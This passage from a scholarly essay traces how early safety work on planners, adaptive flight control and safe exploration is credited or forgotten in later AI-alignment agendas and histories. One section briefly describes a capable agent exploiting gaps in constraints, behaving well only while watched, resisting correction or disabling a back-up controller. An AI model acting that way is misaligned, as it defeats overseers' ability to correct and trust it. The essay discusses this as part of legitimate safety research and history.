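About fifty of the 170 entries in their bibliography date from before 2010, which doesn't suggest a general lack of interest in older research. Most of these fifty come from statistics, econometrics and machine learning, and many concern systems that encounter data unlike what they learned from.

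### Exploration

Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems, so they only outline the work on it and refer readers to two reviews, one of them the survey by García and Fernández. They mention methods that optimise the worst case, limit the probability of a very bad result, or penalise variation in the reward. Heger had published a method of the first kind in 1994, and Geibel and Wysotzki one of the second in 2005. The agenda cites neither paper, but García and Fernández cite both. The credit is therefore indirect, though a short agenda can hardly do more for every paper in a large literature.

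Amodei and colleagues cite Abbeel and Ng for the idea that near-optimal demonstrations by an expert might remove the need for exploration. But Abbeel and Ng's theorem does not require the teacher to perform well, which makes it more useful to an engineer who has only a mediocre pilot.

The outline gives no references for three of its suggestions. One is to do as much of the exploration as possible in a simulator, which Perkins and Barto had already suggested. Another is to let an agent explore only where a trusted policy could still recover, for example by letting an aircraft dive only as long as it can still pull out. Hans and colleagues had tested this approach on their simulated gas turbine eight years earlier.

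The last suggestion is to have a person check risky actions. Amodei and colleagues foresee that the agent may need to ask too often or act too fast for a person to judge. They add that it would need to recognise which actions are risky and find something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe had faced the same difficulty in Electric Elves, an office experiment in which postponing a meeting gave the user more time to reply. They had data from six months of use. The 2016 agenda presents the difficulty as an open challenge, and nothing in it would lead a reader to Electric Elves.

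### Learning agents and human control

In their discussion of verification, Russell and colleagues cite more of the older work than any of the other four documents does. They call adaptive control highly relevant and cite a textbook on it by Karl Åström and Björn Wittenmark. They also say some work exists on verifying neural networks, citing Taylor's 2006 book and a 2010 collection edited by Johann Schumann and Yan Liu. Both books came from people who had worked on NASA's F-15 networks or on monitors for them.

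The agenda gives each of these subjects only part of a sentence. It doesn't mention that NASA had let a neural network adjust the controls of a fighter in flight, or explain why the first design made the network's weights grow. Russell and colleagues correctly cite this work as evidence that the problem is hard and that much remains to be done, but they don't describe what the engineers had already found.

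Russell and colleagues cite a 2006 chapter that Gordon published as Diana Spears, *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents*, but strangely they don't mention reverification. They cite the chapter for partial programs, which let a designer fix some of an agent's behaviour and leave the rest to learning.

Reverification does come up two pages later, among the long-term priorities, where Russell and colleagues ask how to verify systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession. They describe this topic as distinctive to long-term concerns and cite Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 paper for it. Neither contains a verification method, but Gordon's 2000 paper does. Although her method would not work for the hardest case they had in mind, in which an agent must trust its successor's proofs, she had already addressed the question as they first put it.

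The agenda thus divides the older literature between the short term and the long term. Weld and Etzioni, Spears, Taylor and adaptive control all appear under short-term priorities, while many of the long-term references are to Good, Vinge, Omohundro, Bostrom and technical reports from MIRI. A researcher who cared only about very capable systems could read just the second half and find the familiar names.

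One exception is a 1995 paper by Kristian Hammond and colleagues, who worked on planning and had no connection with the OaSiS project. In that paper, an agent "stabilises" its environment when its actions make the environment suit it better over time. Russell and colleagues, in their long-term section, apply this idea to an AI system that gathers resources or changes the world to protect its plans. They define the idea, name its source and use it in an argument, so it receives fuller credit than the safety work of the same period.

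On human control, they recommend research on how a vehicle should hand over to its driver and how human-computer teams should decide when to transfer control. They cite papers from 2000 and 2009 on people's roles in automated systems, but not the Electric Elves studies, which had already examined when to transfer control.

Sorted by subject, the record of the two agendas looks like this:

| Work before 2010 | Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 |
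|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni's planner | A warning quoted, no method | One sentence on the aim, no method |
| Gordon's reverification | A later chapter cited for another idea | Absent |
| Risk-sensitive learning | Absent | Ideas described, details left to surveys |
| Safe exploration | Absent | Abbeel and Ng cited, other work left to surveys |
| Adaptive control | Called relevant, textbook cited | Absent |
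| Neural networks in flight | Two books cited, no findings | Absent |
| States from which a controller can recover | Absent | Credited to control theory |
| When an agent should consult a person | Question posed, other work cited | Question posed, nothing cited |
| System safety | Absent | Absent |

Between them, the two agendas mention most of these subjects but explain only a few. Neither credits Leveson's field, although the 2016 agenda is explicitly about accidents. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of an AI system, and they acknowledge that such problems arise in almost any branch of engineering. They cite the recent verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system as an example of engineers' work on the safety of physical systems, and add that such work had not yet dealt much with modern machine learning.

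### From a method to a slogan

*The First Law of Robotics*, by Weld and Etzioni, remained known among agent researchers. It appeared twice in 1994, in a symposium report and in the proceedings of a national conference, and was reprinted in 2009 in the collection *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*. Editors do not usually reprint a conference paper after fifteen years unless they expect their readers to find it useful. The reprint is therefore good evidence that specialists in multi-agent systems still valued the paper when the alignment field was forming, though it doesn't show how many of them read it.

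A citation count would not reliably measure the paper's influence. The paper was printed in three versions, so a database may split the total or count some citations twice. More importantly, a count gives the same weight to work that built on the planner and work that only mentioned the paper's title.

Gordon compared one of her own tests with how the planner checks an action, and Pynadath and Tambe adapted dont-disturb to uncertain outcomes. Perkins and Barto cited the paper only as one sign of growing interest in safety.

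The 2015 and 2016 research agendas use Weld and Etzioni's paper as Perkins and Barto did. Russell and colleagues cite it as a reason to do safety research, and Amodei and colleagues cite it as an early call for such research. Both agendas present Weld and Etzioni as people who called for work on the problem, and a reader would have to look up the paper to learn that they had started that work themselves.

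## Why the work dropped out of the story

The credit given to this work is uneven. The histories leave out work that the research agendas name. The agendas explain methods from control theory but present Weld and Etzioni's work, which included a planner, only as a call for research. Five explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. Each would produce a different pattern of credit and omission, so the record can provide evidence for or against them.

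### Separate communities

The simplest explanation is that the engineers and the early writers on superintelligence did not read each other's work. The engineers, at places such as the Naval Research Laboratory, Siemens and NASA, wrote about risk, stability and verification for readers in their own disciplines. Most of the writers on superintelligence used different terms, published elsewhere and had different funders.

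Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examine what unites the second group. Its members share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities, which began to form in the early 2000s, have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

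They open with an imagined student who joins a group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums, and later takes a job building language models. Someone who enters the field this way probably learns its history from the same books and forums and has no particular reason to look up a planning paper from 1994.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes a harsher passage, in which the study finds that the community's preferred technical solutions "do not engage with work that falls outside" its boundaries. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning from the study about monoculture, in which a close-knit group comes to rely on the same few ideas.

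Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives examples of this insularity in current research. Many alignment researchers publish on web forums and depend on a small circle of donors, the largest of which is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of language models often "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream conferences. Academics also contributed to the separation, since most of them long dismissed alignment as a fringe subject.

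The best figures concern the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, rather than the one between alignment and control engineering. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. These results make it plausible that alignment researchers are also cut off from control engineers, but Roytburg and Miller did not measure that.

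Alignment researchers knew some of the older work, since both research agendas cited it, so separation cannot be the whole explanation. It better explains why the histories omit the work, because their compilers may never have come across it.

The explanation also works better if we count more than two communities. The engineers were spread over several disciplines and sometimes overlooked one another, as Hans and colleagues did. So the older work had no institution or community of its own to keep its history.

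### A different problem

Defenders of the usual history can reply that it leaves nothing out, because alignment deals with a different problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an introduction to the subject by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ngo is concerned with agents that are much more intelligent than people, have goals that conflict with ours, and may not want to obey us. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could misunderstand an order or lack information, but its safety constraints didn't frustrate any of its goals.

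The defence is strongest when it explains why greater ability can turn a good safeguard into a bad one. Suppose a list of constraints has a gap, so that one in a million of the plans it permits is disastrous. A planner that picks a permitted plan at random and stops there has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster. Now suppose a more capable agent compares ten million such plans, and the disastrous ones score highest because they avoid the inconvenience the constraints were meant to impose. The chance that it finds at least one of them is

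$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 0.99995.$$

The list is the same in both cases. The first agent would run into the gap only by bad luck, while the second is almost certain to find it and has a reason to use it.

The same reasoning applies to tests and monitors. Testing a gas turbine is informative partly because the turbine cannot recognise a test. An agent that understands its overseers may behave well only while they are watching, resist correction, or disable the back-up controller. Cryptographers, who protect messages against an opponent, share some mathematics with engineers who protect them against random noise, but nobody expects a history of cryptography to begin with noisy telephone lines. On this view, a history of alignment need not begin with softbots either.

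Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give the defence some support from an engineering perspective. They describe the systems that safety science was developed for as static and largely closed, following fixed rules that people could understand. A nuclear plant, for example, had well-specified boundaries and clear thresholds for failure. Today's AI systems adapt, interact with the public and perform a wide range of tasks.

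One reply is that several of the older guarantees never assumed a cooperative machine. Perkins and Barto's proof covers any permitted choice, and Sha's switching rule allows for the worst possible command. But these guarantees assume an accurate model of the machine and an agent that cannot act outside its permitted commands. The defence is therefore right that the older work relied on a known model, but only partly right that it relied on a cooperative machine.

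Fearnley and Habli also contrast AI with older systems that had no AI. But Gordon's agents changed their own plans, and NASA's network changed its weights in flight. Although these systems could not deceive anyone, they were not closed machines following fixed rules.

The more serious difficulty with this defence is that alignment researchers have spent much of their time on agents that could not deceive anyone either. For example, they tested side-effect penalties on simple agents in small grid worlds. If those experiments belong to the history of alignment, Weld and Etzioni cannot be left out for working on a different problem. The defence does justify leaving them out of an account that deals only with machines more capable than their overseers, but such an account would also have to leave out much of the field's own experimental work.

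### A technical break

Another explanation is that most AI researchers turned to deep learning after 2012 and could no longer apply Weld and Etzioni's or Gordon's methods directly to the systems they were building. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed hand-written predicates such as "written to tape", but a deep neural network learns its own internal representations from data, and an engineer usually can't point to the part that stands for a tape. Gordon's model checker searched a list of states, which a deep neural network doesn't have.

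If this explanation is right, later researchers should have kept the methods that need only a reward, a cost or a measured state, and dropped those that need hand-written symbols. Much of the record fits. Researchers have used Altman's constrained MDP, almost unchanged, to train chatbots. Amodei and colleagues explained reachability analysis at some length but left out the planner's constraints. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found constrained MDPs, Lyapunov functions and safe exploration in recent use.

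The dates fit less well, because the early alignment writers were not working on neural networks before 2012 either. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked in 2013 how an agent could trust its successor, they worked in formal logic, which is closer to Gordon's methods than to deep learning. NASA's engineers did use neural networks, yet neither agenda describes what they found.

A technical break also explains why engineers would ignore the earlier work better than it explains why historians would. Engineers have good reason to ignore methods they can't use, but histories can still cover them, as histories of aviation cover airships. The *Timeline of AI safety* includes *Frankenstein*, which contains no usable method.

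### How fields write their own history

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that textbooks routinely distort the past. They mention only the parts of earlier work that readers can easily see as contributions to present problems, so the field seems to have been heading towards those problems all along. This distortion need not be deliberate, because textbooks are written to teach current science.

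Recent accounts of AI safety repeat the usual origin story. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and say that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. They connect the agenda's problem of negative side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paper clips. But *Concrete Problems* illustrates that problem with a robot and a vase, and it describes another of its five problems, safe exploration, as one that researchers had already studied a great deal. Roytburg and Miller set out to measure the separation between two fields and took the origin story as background. An article in Transformer that criticises the field for its insularity also traces modern alignment to Yudkowsky.

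Norbert Wiener receives similar treatment. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which makes him an obvious link between control engineering and worries about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites his 1960 warning that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. That warning is easy to include in a history of today's worries because it resembles them, while engineers' decades of work on feedback in the same period are harder to include.

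Kuhn was writing about mature sciences with standard textbooks, and AI alignment is not one. His account is also too general to help much in predicting which works will disappear, since it predicts omissions in nearly every field. A constraint that stops an agent from destroying files is easy to recognize as a contribution to the problem of side effects, so on Kuhn's account, histories of alignment should have included it.

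A source can also be forgotten because its idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing, or even knowing, where it came from. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." For example, control engineers who use a Lyapunov function rarely cite Lyapunov's 1892 thesis.

This may have happened to parts of reinforcement learning. By 2016, planning for the worst case and exploring only where a trusted policy could recover may have seemed so obvious that Amodei and colleagues saw no need to cite a source for either. One of the surveys they recommended does credit Heger, so readers could still find that source, though not easily.

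Merton's account does not fit Weld and Etzioni's planner or Electric Elves. Researchers treat an idea as settled once they have absorbed it, but Amodei and colleagues presented side effects as a problem with little earlier work, and the question of when an agent should consult a person as an open challenge. Citation records could help show whether later researchers absorbed the planner's constraints or reinvented them. If they absorbed them, citations to the 1994 paper should have risen as the idea spread and then fallen while people went on using it. If they reinvented them, their papers should rarely have cited the 1994 paper at any stage.

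### What became of Weld and Etzioni

A method also needs people to promote it, and Weld and Etzioni soon turned to other work. In 1996 they founded Netbot, which built a shopping agent that compared prices on the web. Etzioni later worked on extracting information from web pages, and by 2014 he headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

He became a prominent critic of alarm about superintelligence. In a 2014 essay, *AI Won't Exterminate Us – It Will Empower Us*, he argued that such fears confuse intelligence with autonomy, because making a program smarter does not give it a will of its own. This is compatible with his earlier work, since the softbot was dangerous because it could choose and run commands by itself, even though it was not very intelligent.

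In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni presented the results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that he had asked about timing, not danger. A person can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still think it worth preparing for.

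In a 2017 *New York Times* article, Etzioni returned to Asimov's laws of robotics, calling them elegant but ambiguous and asking what exactly counts as harm in AI. He and Weld had given a formal answer to that question in 1994. This time he proposed three new rules: AI systems should be subject to the laws that apply to their human operators, disclose that they are not human, and keep confidential information private. Readers of the article would have had little reason to think he had once designed a planner to avoid harm.

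Weld was less dismissive in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2019), a paper he wrote with Gagan Bansal on how to make AI systems understandable to people. They called the paper-clip example fanciful but used it to illustrate how hard it is to balance several aims in one utility function.

There is only weak evidence that the field forgot Etzioni's early contribution because he later disputed its main concern. Russell and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni only weeks after Etzioni's first essay, and Amodei and colleagues cited them in 2016, when his views were well known. Andrew Ng is also a sceptic, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, yet the 2016 agenda credits his work with Abbeel.

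Abbeel's case suggests that personal connections may help a work be remembered. He later wrote papers with Russell and other alignment researchers at Berkeley, including one in 2016 on how a robot can learn what a person wants. Weld and Etzioni had no comparable later work on harmful side effects to lead new readers back to the planner. But their careers can't explain why the histories also omit Heger, Gordon and the NASA engineers.

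### The dispute over what AI safety is

Since 2024, several researchers have disagreed about where the field's boundaries should lie, and each answer changes which earlier work counts as part of its history. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety belongs to the long tradition of making technology safe. In their view, concern about existential risk has "perhaps overshadowed" decades of engineering progress.

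Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "reinforcement learning" with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to include terms connected with the design, deployment, operation or removal of a system. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations outwards from eleven influential works, including both research agendas. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept 383 papers, about 14 per cent of the total.

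They sorted these papers into eight categories by the risk each addressed. The largest category was noisy or unusual data, followed by lack of monitoring and systems built to the wrong requirements. Another was unsafe exploration. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which included agents that tamper with their own reward and the few papers on existential risk.

The review is good evidence that most peer-reviewed work on AI safety is about ordinary failures. It is weaker evidence about the field's overall priorities because it leaves out web forums and most unreviewed papers, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Its search terms also bring in a lot of work on robust image classifiers, whose designers may not have considered themselves safety researchers.

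The review has a larger gap as history. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh infer that AI safety grew naturally out of control theory and reliability engineering because the new papers resemble work in those fields, but two groups can arrive at similar methods independently. The search was also not designed to find early work, and the chart of publications by year starts in 2015. The titles of Heger's paper and of Geibel and Wysotzki's contain "risk" but none of the three safety words, so the search would find these papers only if their abstracts or keywords contained one of those words. Another rule excluded work tied to a very particular application, which could remove much of the research on flight control.

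Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a broad field too, but they reject engineering as its definition. They compare three ways of deciding what counts as AI safety research:

| Definition | What belongs to the field | Does the work of 1986 to 2008 belong? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Yes, where it concerned AI systems |
| Catastrophic Conception | Research on catastrophic harm from future AI | Almost none of it |
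| Engineering Conception | Research that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Leveson's field and much of the flight research, but the planners less clearly |

The last column applies their definitions to the older work, which they don't discuss. They prefer the Safety Conception partly because it explains why research as different as philosophical arguments about power-seeking and software that detects unusual inputs belongs in one field. They also expect it to reduce harm more, because funders and governments would judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on AI goals and many proposals for regulation, however useful.

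Part of their argument against the Engineering Conception is that harm from autonomous, agentic AI has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. This may be true of Leveson's discipline, where systems such as the Therac-25 did not choose their own goals, but it isn't true of engineering more broadly. An Electric Elves assistant cancelled meetings on its own initiative, and Weld and Etzioni designed their planner for an agent that chose how to achieve its goals.

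System-safety researchers Kroll and colleagues object instead that people wrongly treat AI as an alien technology for which safety has to be "reinvented from scratch", even though safety science has studied disasters in complex systems for decades. They cite the Challenger explosion, the Therac-25 and Boeing's 737 MAX, where organisational or commercial pressures kept people from addressing risks they knew about or could have discovered. They reject the idea of risk "from AI" because, in their view, harm arises from the whole system of people, incentives and machines.

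Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar case against the *International AI Safety Report* published that January. The report, by 96 experts, recommends system-safety approaches at the start of its section on managing risk, but Dobbe notes that its executive summary leaves them out. Dobbe explains the neglect more sympathetically than Kroll and colleagues do, saying that computer scientists naturally reach for technical tools and that accepted safety practices for new technologies have often taken decades to develop.

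This criticism applies to much of the older work too. Weld and Etzioni's planner, Gordon's model checker and Geibel and Wysotzki's learning methods are all technical fixes for a component, and none deals with managers who ignore warnings or reward haste. Critics who want to restore Leveson to the history therefore have no particular reason to restore this work. Those who date the field from Bostrom and Yudkowsky also have little reason to include research on the safety of ordinary AI agents, such as one that only tidied files.

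The work fits awkwardly into traditional safety science, which Fearnley and Habli define as protecting human health, property and the environment. A deleted thesis might count as damaged property, but a cancelled meeting with a division director would hardly count as a safety failure. Researchers on software agents had already broadened the idea of harm in the 1990s.

### Which explanations fit

The most useful cases are those where one explanation predicts credit and another predicts omission:

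| What later authors did | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The timeline lists *Frankenstein* but not Weld and Etzioni | Separate communities, Kuhn | Different problem, technical break |
| Burden's chapter includes a simulator with hazards from 2019 but not the robot of 1993 | Separate communities, Kuhn | Different problem |
| Amodei and colleagues explain reachability analysis but not the planner they also cite | Technical break | Separate communities |
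| They ask when an agent should consult a person but do not cite Electric Elves | Separate communities | Different problem, Merton |
| Russell and colleagues cite Good and Vinge on verifying self-modifying systems, but cite Gordon only for something else | Kuhn | Separate communities, Merton |
| Amodei and colleagues credit Abbeel and Ng | Technical break | The authors' later views |

The histories and the agendas need different explanations. Separation and Kuhn's account together explain the histories well. Burden and his co-authors started from existential risk and followed the people who had written about it, and the timeline's compilers took several entries from a source within that tradition. Searching this way would turn up Wiener and Vinge, but probably not a conference paper on planning. The separation need not have been hostile or even deliberate.

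The agendas were written with knowledge of some of the older work, so the technical break explains more in their case. They drew on ideas that would help with learning systems, and these came more from control theory and reinforcement learning than from planning. This was reasonable for a research agenda, but it meant that the part of Weld and Etzioni's paper that still seemed useful was the warning.

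The best justification for leaving the older work out of some accounts is that it addressed a different problem, but this explains few of the omissions, because most of the writers who left it out also covered ordinary agents. Merton's process probably accounts for a few missing names in reinforcement learning. Etzioni's later views explain the least, since both agendas cited him after he had made those views public.
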